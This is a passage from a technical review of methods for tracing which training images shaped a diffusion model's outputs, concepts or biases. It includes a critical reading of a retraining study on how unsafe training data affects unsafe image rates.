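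The comparison also shows how much each ingredient contributes. These are the LDS results, in percent, for generated images, using gradients from 100 steps. CIFAR contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ArtBench contains paintings.

| | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Trained weights | 35.7 million | 35.7 million | 25.5 million | 25.5 million |
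| Similarity of pixels | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Similarity according to CLIP | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Dot product of gradients | 4.0 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| DAS | 30.7 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

TRAK's improvement over plain dot products shows the value of accounting for curvature, as in the example with two weights. DAS does best in every test, but its rank correlation of about 0.3 is still weak, since the predicted order accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the actual order. DAS did better on real photographs and paintings that the model hadn't trained on, scoring 33.2 on CIFAR-10 and 40.8 on ArtBench-2. The evaluation is also somewhat at odds with the argument for DAS, because it scores methods by how well they predict the loss, which Lin and colleagues consider a poor measure of change.

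Mlodozeniec and colleagues point to the curvature estimate instead. TRAK estimates curvature from the gradients of the loss, so replacing the loss also changes the curvature estimate. Their estimate doesn't contain the true noise, so the same replacement would leave it unchanged. With the ordinary loss as its output measure, their method scored higher than D-TRAK in all their tests. D-TRAK's unusual replacement for the loss may therefore have helped partly by compensating for a poor curvature estimate.

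### Unlearning the generated picture

Another way to find influential images is to make the model forget the picture it generated. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) introduced this method for text-to-image models. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model to raise its loss on the generated picture, then checks which training images the copy also has a higher loss on.

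This might work because, when the output measure is the loss, swapping the generated picture and the training image doesn't change the influence function's score, gᵀ · H⁻¹ · gⱼ. Unlearning the picture should therefore change the loss on a training image as much as unlearning that image would change the loss on the picture. This takes much less computation, because the model has to unlearn only the one picture rather than each training image separately. But the symmetry holds only for small changes, and maximising the loss on the picture alone also makes the model forget unrelated things.

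Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, limit the damage by continuing to train on the real data while the model unlearns the picture. They stop when the loss on the picture is close to that of an untrained network. They then compare each training image's loss before and after:

score = (loss after − loss before) / (loss after + loss before)

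A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09, so the same increase scores higher if the model originally handled the image well. The method averages the score over 100 noise draws, using the same draws for every image.

To test the method, called MUCS, the researchers generated 20 pictures and removed the 2 percent of training images that scored highest for each picture, up to 40 percent of the data in total. They retrained the model from scratch, regenerated the pictures from the same starting noise and compared them with the originals. As a control, they repeated the process after removing random images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a picture changed more after the targeted removal than another did after the random one, which is 0.5 for a useless method and 1 for a perfect one.

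MUCS scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on ArtBench-10 and 0.76 on COCO. The COCO score fell to 0.61 when each measurement used different noise, so sharing the noise accounts for much of the method's accuracy. The 2024 unlearning method scored between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than random removal. It had outperformed earlier methods on its developers' own benchmarks, and Serrà and colleagues suggest that its settings may be hard to get right.

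### Comparing the scores of two models

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed measuring a training image's influence by score discrepancy, which is how much the score around the generated picture would change if the model had been trained without that image. The score is the direction in which a slightly noisy picture becomes more probable, and the model uses it to remove noise. For the models that Ho and colleagues introduced, score discrepancy amounts to the difference in noise guesses that DAS uses, but the definition also covers flow-matching models.

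Their estimate, called TID, combines this target with Kronecker-factored curvature, shared noise and gradients rescaled to the same length. To keep the calculation manageable, TID adds up the numbers in the model's output before taking the gradient, so opposite changes in different parts of the picture can cancel out. They also trained a small network to reproduce TID's rankings from the image model's activations. This network attributes a picture in milliseconds, faster than the image model can generate one.

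Liu and colleagues repeated the retraining test with these methods and several others. The figures are AUCs, averaged over four measures of how much a picture changed:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity according to CLIP | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Similarity according to DINO | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
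| TID (score discrepancy) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Small network trained on TID's rankings | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

They also changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10. Replacing the summed output with D-TRAK's squared length lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.81, and replacing it with the ordinary loss lowered it to 0.76. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that the loss is the wrong thing to differentiate. Switching to the kind of curvature estimate that Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer lowered the AUC to 0.79, although it had outperformed the alternative in their work.

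The puzzle that Zheng and colleagues found remains partly unsolved. TID leaves out two correction factors that its derivation requires, but restoring them made almost no difference. Restoring the gradients' original lengths made the results worse. The theory suggests a useful general form for the score, but researchers still choose many of the details by experiment.

### The size of the tested models

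The largest training set in the LDS comparison has 50,000 images, each 32 pixels wide. Friedrich and colleagues used about 160 times as many images (7.94 million), and LAION-5B has more than 100,000 times as many. FLUX.1-dev has about 12 billion weights, over 300 times as many as the CIFAR model. Serrà and colleagues used full datasets and captions, but their images are at most 64 pixels wide, and they say their setup is far from the datasets behind current large models.

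The ArtBench models are versions of Stable Diffusion, but Lin and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained 25.5 million additional ones on the paintings. The methods rank only those paintings. If such a model drew every nurse as a woman because of its original training data, the responsible photographs wouldn't be among the candidates.

Larger training sets may also make individual images less influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough training data, the probability of a generated picture hardly depended on which half of the data they removed. Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40 percent of the training data and got very similar pictures from the same starting noise. If hundreds of thousands of photographs support the same association, the effect of any one of them may be too small to measure. Unless the model has memorised a particular image, an investigator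 would then have to look for influential groups of images.

### Influence or resemblance

Papers on attribution often show a generated picture next to the training images with the highest scores. A resemblance between them, such as a misty landscape beside other misty landscapes, doesn't show that the method works, because a program could search for similar pictures without using the model and produce an equally convincing display. That search could even return pictures the model never trained on, which can't have influenced the output.

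A training image that closely matches an output may also have no measurable influence if the training set contains many near-duplicates of it. When Dai and Gifford searched for the most influential images, many had no obvious connection to the output, and some ranked highly for several unrelated outputs. These images may have had an influence that people can't see. Or the method could be the cause, because it removes an image by dropping several models that were also trained on thousands of other images.

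To test whether an attribution method measures more than resemblance, researchers can compare it with a plain similarity search and check both against retrained models. In the LDS comparison, DAS did far better than CLIP or pixel similarity, so its scores contain information about the model that resemblance alone doesn't provide. The retraining tests on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10 support this conclusion.

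The evidence is weaker on COCO, the dataset most like those used to train text-to-image models. A similarity search with DINO did about as well as DAS and MUCS and slightly better than D-TRAK. TID scored higher, but its lead over DINO is only about one and a half times the standard error, assuming the two results are independent. The 2024 unlearning paper also reports that simple matching of image features did better than earlier attribution methods for text-to-image models. One of the four measures of change uses CLIP, which may favour methods that select images by similar features. Both similarity searches scored highest on that measure.

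Some shortcuts assume that influential images resemble the output. To save time, Lin and colleagues also tested a version of DAS that first uses CLIP to find the 1,000 training images most similar to the output and gives all others a score of zero. This works well if the assumption holds, but it would miss a picture of an empty hospital ward that helped teach the model what a nurse looks like.

The methods also differ in which images they rank as most influential. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked images of each pair of methods and found that almost no pair had more than 35 percent in common. Combining MUCS with three similarity measures that take little compute raised its AUC on COCO from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.71. Someone who wants to remove the images behind a harmful picture could get quite different lists from two methods that both pass the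 retraining test, and would have to retrain the model to learn which list works.

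## Estimating what taught the model a concept or a bias

Suppose a model draws a nurse in a hospital corridor, and someone wants to know which training photographs led it to draw the nurse as a woman. Ranking training images by their influence on the whole picture could return mostly corridors, since the corridor fills most of the frame. Even a ranking without this problem would explain only this picture, and the photographs that influenced it may have little to do with how often the model draws nurses as women.

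*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first problem with a generated pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu. TRAK, the method that compares shortened gradients, ranked other pencil drawings highest, but the company that owns Pikachu would want to know which pictures of the character the model had learned from.

### Replacing the output gradient

An influence function combines an output gradient, the inverse curvature and a training image's gradient. Concept-TRAK replaces the output gradient with one for a single concept. It needs a prompt c that includes the concept and a prompt c₋ that leaves it out, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The network guesses the noise in the same noisy picture under both prompts, and the difference is

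d = ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, c₋)

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the same kind of difference. Concept-TRAK uses it to set a target slightly beyond the current guess:

target = ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + λ · d

concept loss = ‖target − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

If one entry of the guess is 5 with the concept and 3 without it, and λ is 0.5, the target for that entry is 6. The calculation treats the target as fixed, so the gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make the model express the concept more strongly. A training image scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in the same direction, after the correction for curvature.

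The choice of prompts would matter a great deal when tracing a bias. If a model already draws women for "nurse", adding "female" hardly changes its prediction, so d contains little information about gender. Comparing "female nurse" with "male nurse" gives a larger difference, but the result may only show which images taught the model to follow those words. Park and colleagues didn't test a bias of this kind.

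They also changed how they compute the training images' gradients. Their training loss pulls the model's estimate of the finished picture towards the training image. They add noise to the image by running a deterministic sampler backwards, which removes the randomness. They then rescale the gradient from each step to length 1.

The method offers local attribution, which uses the noisy pictures from one run, and global attribution, which uses many runs. For a generated picture of a bulldog-like dog, local attribution for "dog" returned pictures of bulldogs.

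Computing the gradients for 100,000 training images took 32 GPU-hours, twice as long as for TRAK, and each concept then took three minutes. At that rate, computing the gradients for the 7.94 million images that Friedrich and colleagues used would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. This is close to the total for their 21 training runs, though the models and processors may not be comparable.

### Red triangles and smiling men with glasses

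To test the method, Park and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 images of coloured shapes that included blue triangles, blue circles and red circles but no red triangles. The model could still draw a red triangle on request. They measured what fraction of the ten highest-ranked training images had the right shape, and what fraction had the right colour. Concept-TRAK, which produces a separate ranking for each trait, averaged 0.85. D-TRAK and DAS averaged 0.50 and TRAK 0.45.

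The older methods couldn't have scored higher than 0.50. Every triangle in the training data is blue and every red shape is a circle, so no image can be right for both shape and colour. D-TRAK and DAS returned only triangles, scoring 1.00 for shape and 0.00 for colour. The test therefore shows that a single ranking can't cover both shape and colour, but it doesn't show that the older rankings were poor.

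A test with photographs of faces has the same built-in limit. Park and colleagues left every picture of a smiling man with glasses out of the training data, then generated such pictures and looked for the sources of the three traits. No training image had more than two of the traits, so a single ranking can average at most 0.67. DAS scored 0.67 and Concept-TRAK scored 0.97. For combinations that did occur in training, DAS scored slightly higher than Concept-TRAK (0.96 against 0.92).

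The customisation benchmark is closer to ordinary use. Park and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 twenty new concepts from example pictures, generated images such as a tattoo of a particular snake, and searched for the examples among 100,000 LAION images. In an ablation on 48 generated images, they added the parts of the method one by one and measured how often the examples ranked in the top ten:

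| Method | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.04 |
| With the concept gradient | 0.26 |
| With the new training loss as well | 0.34 |
| With noise from the backward sampler as well | 0.56 |
| With rescaled gradients as well | 0.96 |

The largest gain came from rescaling, which has nothing to do with concepts, though the gains may depend on the order in which the additions were made. The benchmark is also an odd test of influence, because Park and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and learned only a new token for each concept. The example pictures therefore never changed the weights whose changes the formula describes.

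### Averaging over many pictures

Older methods can also estimate what taught the model a concept if one averages their output gradients over many pictures that share it. Park and colleagues tested this with 256 generated pictures per concept, varying the other traits at random for the shapes and faces. On the shapes, D-TRAK scored 1.00, Concept-TRAK 0.95 and DAS 0.85. All three scored 1.00 on the faces and between 0.89 and 0.91 on the customisation benchmark. Concept-TRAK therefore had an advantage in these tests only for single pictures, whereas studying a bias involves many pictures.

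Averaging helps less when the pictures share something besides the concept. In another test, all 256 pictures came from one full prompt, such as "cat in the style of graffiti art". A vision-language model checked whether the top-ranked training images contained the object or the style. For the object, Concept-TRAK scored 1.00, TRAK 0.13, and D-TRAK and DAS 0.00. For the style, D-TRAK and DAS scored 0.93, almost as high as Concept-TRAK's 0.95. Averaging over generated pictures of nurses would have the same problem. Nearly all of the nurses wear uniforms, so averaging wouldn't separate the uniform from the nurse's gender.

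### Containing a concept and teaching it

Park and colleagues also applied global attribution to unsafe content. For nudity, they compared the prompt "person, nude, naked" with "person". For violence, they compared a list of words including "zombie", "bloody" and "gore" with an empty prompt, so the difference covers zombies as well as violence. They presented the highest-ranked training images as the sources of the content, but they reported no scores for this case study and didn't remove the images to see whether the model's output changed.

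None of Park and colleagues' numerical tests involved removing images either. They counted a training image as correct if it contained the concept, so a plain search for images of glasses could pass. The test can also penalise a correct answer. For pictures of jaguars, only 19 percent of the top-ranked images showed jaguars, and some of the others showed tigers. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned this rare animal partly from similar ones. If so, the tiger images were a real influence, but the test counted them as wrong.

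They give two reasons for not using the linear datamodeling score, which compares predictions with retrained models. First, the score often needs 64 or more retrained models, and training one text-to-image model of barely adequate quality on COCO takes about eight GPU-days. Second, a model can learn a common concept from a few examples, so removing half the data may leave the concept intact. The second objection is fair, but it also means that someone could delete every image on the list and still get the same harmful output.

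### How a response develops during denoising

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the watercolour dog example, designed Concept Attribution through Dynamic Trajectories (CADT) to recover the differences lost in a single score. The method compares what happens inside the network at successive denoising steps.

CADT runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with a target condition such as "red triangle" and once with a reference such as "blue triangle", and subtracts the activations:

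response = activations(xₜ, t, target) − activations(xₜ, t, reference)

Most of what the two runs share cancels out. The method records how strong the response is at several layers and how its direction changes from one step to the next. It does this for the generated picture and for every training image, which gives each a long list of numbers, h. Leaving aside that it processes the list in blocks, the score is

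h(output)ᵀ · (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ · h(training image)

where Z is the table of these lists for all training images and λI is the damping. TRAK's score has the same form but uses gradients. A gradient estimates how learning from an image would change the weights, whereas activations show only how the finished model responds to it. The counterfactual in CADT is a change of prompt, not a change of training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing an image's list from the table isn't equivalent to removing the image and retraining.

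On their own version of the red-triangle test, CADT averaged 93 percent for the top ten images. D-TRAK again found only one of the two traits, this time colour instead of shape, so the trait that dominates a whole-image ranking can differ between similar experiments.

A test with wrong labels comes closer to tracing bad training data. Zhang and colleagues relabelled some animal photographs as plants, trained a model on the result, and searched for the sources of pictures generated under the label "plant". For the mislabelled animals, 38 percent of CADT's top five results were correct, compared with 36 percent of D-TRAK's. For real plants, the figures were 95 and 84 percent. Ordinary cosine similarity between the same lists did better on the mislabelled animals, at 53 percent, and nearly as well on real plants, at 94 percent. The recorded responses seem useful, but the more elaborate comparison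 didn't help here.

On paintings, CADT identified styles almost perfectly but objects poorly. With five styles, only 19 percent of its top five images contained the right object when the generated picture combined an object with a style. Zhang and colleagues name Concept-TRAK as a baseline but give no precision scores for it, so these results don't show which method is more accurate.

They used Concept-TRAK to test their claim about hidden differences. They chose 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores and compared the model's responses within each pair. The median distance between responses was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph with different noise. The paired photographs therefore produced different responses, as one might expect, but the experiment doesn't show that they taught the model different things.

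Retraining gave some support to the rankings. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked paintings, the retrained models differed more from the original than they did after the same number of random deletions. They didn't compare this with deleting paintings chosen only because they resemble the output, and none of their tests involved harmful content.

### Removing a whole group

When no single photograph has much effect, researchers can measure the effect of a group, such as all pictures in one style or from one website. Adding up scores for individual pictures ignores any overlap between them. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates a group's effect by making a copy of the model unlearn that group. The copy learns to treat pictures from the group as if they belonged to the remaining data, while an extra loss keeps its other responses close to the original model's.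 GUDA then uses a lower bound on log-probability to measure how much less probable a generated picture is under the copy than under the original.

Murata and colleagues checked this against models retrained without each group. On CIFAR-10, where the groups were ten kinds of object, GUDA identified the same most influential group as retraining for 72.7 percent of 2,048 generated pictures. Adding up DAS scores for individual images did almost as well, at 71.6 percent, so it isn't always a bad approximation. GUDA took 2 hours in total, DAS took 35 and retraining took 208.

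For 16 painting styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, GUDA matched the results of retraining for 45.6 percent of 320 pictures, and CLIP similarity matched them for 33.8 percent. The reference models were all fine-tuned from the same Stable Diffusion weights, so leaving out a style removed its fine-tuning pictures but not what the original model had already learned about it. Murata and colleagues did not test demographic groups, which they warn would raise fairness questions.

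### Dividing a bias among contributors

Removing one group at a time has the same weakness as removing one word at a time, and Shapley values address it in both cases. Let v be a measured property of the trained model. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in v when its data is added to the training set, taken over every order in which the contributors could be added.

Suppose three contributors add photographs to a balanced dataset, and v is the number of percentage points by which the share of women among generated nurses exceeds 50. A and B supply similar photographs of female nurses, so either one raises v to 30 and adding the other changes nothing. C supplies hospital scenes, which have no effect alone but add 12 points once A or B is present. The table shows how much each contributor adds in each order:

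| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 17 | 8 |

The averages add up to 42, which is the whole skew. If we instead removed contributors one at a time from the full dataset, A and B would seem to have no effect, and C would seem to be the only source of the skew.

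In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied a model that generates faces, treating 50 celebrities as the contributors of their own photographs. Fifty contributors form more than a quadrillion possible sets, so the team trained on only a sample of them. To shorten the training, they cut the model from 274 million weights to 71 million and fine-tuned the smaller version for 500 steps on each sampled set. Each set took 22.9 minutes, about a tenth of the time for full retraining.

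The property they attributed was the model's demographic diversity. They sorted generated faces into 20 clusters and calculated

diversity = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of faces in cluster k. The result is 0 if every face falls in one cluster and about 3.0 if the faces are spread evenly. A vision-language model supplied the representations behind the clusters, so the score may also reflect differences that aren't demographic.

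The estimated Shapley values predicted the diversity of retrained models only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.26. Pixel similarity had a correlation of 0.22, with an overlapping confidence interval, and D-TRAK's correlation was negative, at −0.27. Removing the 40 percent of celebrities with the highest Shapley values lowered diversity by 7.8 percent, compared with 6.6 percent when the celebrities were chosen by pixel similarity. The difference was larger when the researchers kept only the top 60 percent, which raised diversity by 20.0 percent with Shapley values and 8.9 percent with pixel similarity. The method was thus better at finding the celebrities who reduced diversity. Those with the highest values tended to belong to the less common clusters.

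### Shapley values without retraining

In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) avoid training a model for each set of contributors. Instead, they generate pictures with the finished model, using only the prompts that belong to those contributors. To simulate a model trained without a certain clothing brand, for example, they leave out that brand's prompts. They measure the pictures, fit a collection of decision trees that predicts the measurement from the list of contributors, and calculate the Shapley values directly from the trees.

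One test used FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned on products from 100 brands. Each set took 35 minutes to process, compared with 105 minutes for fine-tuning, so the 800 sampled sets would take about 20 days on one processor instead of 58. The resulting values predicted the variety of fine-tuned models' pictures with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the 2024 method. Results were better for a small model trained on 20 kinds of object, with a correlation of 0.80 for one measure of image quality.

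The shortcut assumes that a contributor's pictures barely affect what the model draws for anyone else's prompts. Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing results from simulated sets with results from actual training. For the small model, the two rankings of the sets by FID were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. For FLUX.1-dev, the correlations were only 0.44 and 0.50 on the two measures. The assumption is especially doubtful for stereotypes. If one contributor's hospital scenes affect how the model draws nurses for another contributor's prompts, leaving out the first contributor's prompts won't reveal that effect.

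Even so, Lu and colleagues used SurrogateSHAP to trace a bias to its source and then checked the answer by retraining. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images of skin lesions from ten hospitals and ran two classifiers on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers' outputs had a correlation of 0.21, when ideally it would be zero. SurrogateSHAP gave hospital 7 the highest value. Many of that hospital's images showed body hair, which was more common among male patients, and dark pigmentation, which doctors associate with melanoma.

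After Lu and colleagues removed hospital 7 and retrained the model, the correlation fell to 0.0005. Removing the hospital whose own labels linked sex and melanoma most strongly only lowered it to 0.11, so the Shapley estimate had found a source that a count of the labels would have missed. The result still depends on the two classifiers, which may have treated hair as a sign of a male patient. With only ten hospitals, the researchers could also have retrained the model without each one in turn to see whether removing any of the others had the same effect.

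## Retraining models on different data

Researchers can also remove unsafe images from the training data and retrain the model, as Lu and colleagues did with one hospital's suspect images. Audits show that large training sets contain unsafe images, but they do not measure how much safer a model would have been without them.

### Seven versions of one dataset

In the most direct test, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-weight diffusion transformer on seven datasets that differ in size and share of unsafe images. They kept the architecture, text encoder, number of training steps (100,000) and random seed constant.

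The researchers started with 7.94 million images made by other image generators, mostly FLUX. LlavaGuard classified 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe. The researchers deleted these to create the clean dataset. To create two versions with more contamination, they added copies of the same 96,000 images until unsafe images made up 5 or 9.6 percent of the total. They also randomly sampled two smaller datasets with the original contamination rate, and put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of one million.

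Each model generated one image for each of the 10,000 test prompts, 1,000 of them harmless and 9,000 adversarial (meant to provoke one of nine kinds of unsafe image). LlavaGuard and the three other classifiers then classified the images. The rates below are LlavaGuard's unless stated otherwise.

Lead author Felix Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided some of the computing time. The team has released its models, images and safety labels to researchers, so others can check the results.

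| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Contamination rate | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
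| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |

The unsafe rate rose with the contamination rate, and since only the data changed, the unsafe training images must have caused the rise. Retraining with another seed reproduced the rates for 0, 1.2 and 9.6 percent contamination to within 0.4 points. A larger check with five seeds is harder to rely on, because the first row and the first column of its published results contain the same numbers for both datasets, which looks like a copying error. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

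On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1 percent unsafe images, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination affects only adversarial prompts. The test is too small to show that. Raising contamination from 0 to 1.2 percent increased the share of unsafe images on adversarial prompts by about a quarter. The same relative increase on harmless prompts would mean three more unsafe images in a thousand, too few to detect in a sample of this size.

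### Proportion, count and exposure

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe rate of 20.6 percent in the full dataset and 26.2 percent in the set of one million, so the number of unsafe images doesn't determine the rate by itself. A million-image set with only 12,100 unsafe images scored 21.5 percent, which isn't significantly different from the full dataset's rate. The proportion of unsafe images seems to be what matters. The smallest dataset doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because 100,000 images are too few to train the model well.

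The proportion of unsafe images in a dataset is hard to separate from exposure, the total number of times the model processes an unsafe image during training. Every model processed 256 images per step for 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million images. Models trained on the full dataset therefore processed each image about three times, and those trained on the set of one million processed each about 26 times. At 1.2 percent contamination, a model trained on either dataset processes unsafe images roughly 310,000 times, and at 9.6 percent, about 2.5 million times.

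To separate the effect of proportion from that of exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model at 0.6 percent contamination for twice as long. This doubled its exposure but raised the unsafe rate only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. The model at 1.2 percent contamination, which reached the same exposure after 100,000 steps, had an unsafe rate of 20.0 percent on the same prompts. This suggests that proportion matters more, but the comparison rests on one training run, and the gap of 1.2 points isn't much larger than the sampling error.

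The effect also levels off. The researchers fitted this curve, where p is the contamination rate in percent:

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fitted curve reaches half of its total increase at 1.2 percent contamination, and the rate never exceeds about 27 percent. The close fit is unsurprising, since the curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven datasets cover only four contamination rates. But the curve also roughly predicted the result for the 0.6 percent model, which wasn't used in the fit. It predicted a rise of 3.3 points over the clean model, and the measured rise was 2.7.

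The effect may have levelled off partly because the datasets at 5 and 9.6 percent repeated the same 96,000 unsafe images. A dataset with 800,000 different unsafe images might have a larger effect. Variety made little difference at 1.2 percent, where 12,100 different images had about the same effect as 96,000, but the researchers didn't vary it at higher rates.

### The share that filtering removes

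The share of unsafe outputs attributable to the unsafe training images is the share that disappears when somebody filters them out:

(20.6 − 16.6) / 20.6 = 0.19

Filtering therefore removes about a fifth of the unsafe images at the original contamination rate. With the other three classifiers, the share is between 16 and 23 percent. When contamination starts at 9.6 percent, filtering removes 37 percent of the unsafe images.

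Friedrich and colleagues also describe their result as a 17-fold amplification, because 1.2 percent contamination led to 20.6 percent unsafe outputs. This is misleading because the clean model produced 16.6 percent unsafe outputs with no contamination, which by the same calculation would be an infinite amplification. The ratio also compares a random sample of training images with outputs from a set of prompts, nine-tenths of which are adversarial. On the harmless prompts, the contaminated model's unsafe rate was 0.9 percent, below its 1.2 percent contamination rate.

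The unsafe rate rose more slowly at higher levels of contamination. Up to 1.2 percent contamination, each additional percentage point raised the unsafe rate by about 3.3 points. Between 1.2 and 5 percent, each point raised it by 1.3 points, and above 5 percent by 0.2.

### What remains on clean data

Most of the unsafe rate remains after filtering. The researchers call this remainder the floor, and they trained more models to find out what causes it:

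| Clean training data | Images | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard finds every image safe | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| All four classifiers find every image safe | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard finds every image safe, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| All four find every image safe, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real web images that LlavaGuard finds safe | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

One possible cause is unsafe images that the filter missed. A majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0 percent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. Excluding every image that any classifier flagged removed 14.7 percent of the data but lowered the floor by only 3 points. In the smaller, equal-sized sets, the stricter filter lowered it by 1.5 points. LlavaGuard also classified the outputs, so a kind of unsafe image that it consistently misses couldn't add much to the measured rate.

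Borderline images are a more plausible contributor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models without prompts on labelled photographs of faces and clothes. The share of generated images with a given attribute differed from the share in the data by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for clear-cut attributes and 3.3 to 4.7 points for attributes that are a matter of degree. When an attribute is a matter of degree, many images lie close to the classifier's dividing line, so slight changes move many of them across it. Safety is also a matter of degree, so a model trained on images that are barely safe will probably generate some that are slightly unsafe, especially when the prompt steers it toward unsafe content.

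The classifiers may also raise false alarms. Friedrich and colleagues report no human labels for the generated images. In their training records, the clean model and the 1.2 percent model both scored about 33.5 percent after 25,000 steps, roughly twice the clean model's final rate. The clean model can hardly have learned more about violence or nudity by then than by the end of training, so LlavaGuard was probably reacting to badly drawn images. The researchers saw this happen when a later model deteriorated and its visual defects set off the classifier.

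False alarms are unlikely to account for all of the clean model's flagged images, since all four classifiers flagged some, from 9.2 to 19.3 percent. But they would change the estimated share of unsafe images that filtering removes. If half of the clean model's flagged images were false alarms, and the 1.2 percent model produced just as many false alarms, the true rates would be 8.3 and 12.3 percent, and filtering would remove a third of the unsafe images instead of a fifth. Having people label a few hundred of the flagged images would help estimate how many are false alarms.

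The floor on real images shows that the problem isn't limited to training on generated images, but it is harder to interpret because the two datasets also differ in their subjects and captions. More realistic output alone might make the classifier flag more images.

### The text encoder's contribution

Friedrich and colleagues then tried different text encoders. The floor was 16.6 percent with the standard encoder (T5-Gemma), 14.7 percent with CLIP, and 9.6 percent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content. SafeCLIP's floor is 35 percent lower than ordinary CLIP's. The 42 percent reduction that the researchers report is relative to T5-Gemma, which has a different design. Filtering still helped with every encoder, by 3.4 to 4.1 points.

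The encoder therefore has a considerable effect on the floor. To test whether it represents unsafe requests in one identifiable direction, the researchers subtracted the average vector of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones. They then removed the resulting direction v from each text vector e:

new e = e − (e · v / ‖v‖²) · v

If v is (1, 0) and e is (3, 2), the new vector is (0, 2), which has no component along v. Over 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, the unsafe rate was 15.6 percent before the change, 16.8 percent after it, and 15.4 percent when a random direction was removed instead. These differences are within the margin of error.

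The researchers take this as a sign that the floor comes from the image network. The test rules out a simple fix, but the encoder could still contribute to the floor. It could represent blood, weapons and nudity in separate directions, in which case removing their average would leave most of each in place. SafeCLIP, which differs from CLIP in far more than one direction, did lower the floor.

### Unsafe scenes from safe parts

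Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model composes unsafe scenes from parts it has seen in safe images. A model that has learned to draw kitchen knives, frightened faces and dark alleys could produce an image of an assault without having seen one. They reach this explanation by elimination and don't test it directly.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reported that diffusion models can combine concepts they never saw together, though not always. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on small synthetic images of simple shapes and chose which combinations to leave out. Models that had seen three quarters of the combinations of four shapes and eight colours drew all the missing ones correctly. Size and shape were harder to combine. Again after seeing three quarters of the combinations,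 the models got the shape right in 94 percent of the new ones and the size right in 72 percent.

The models improved when trained on more combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same combinations. This might also explain why extra copies of the same unsafe images had little effect beyond 5 percent contamination. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that composition fails more often as researchers withhold more combinations from training.

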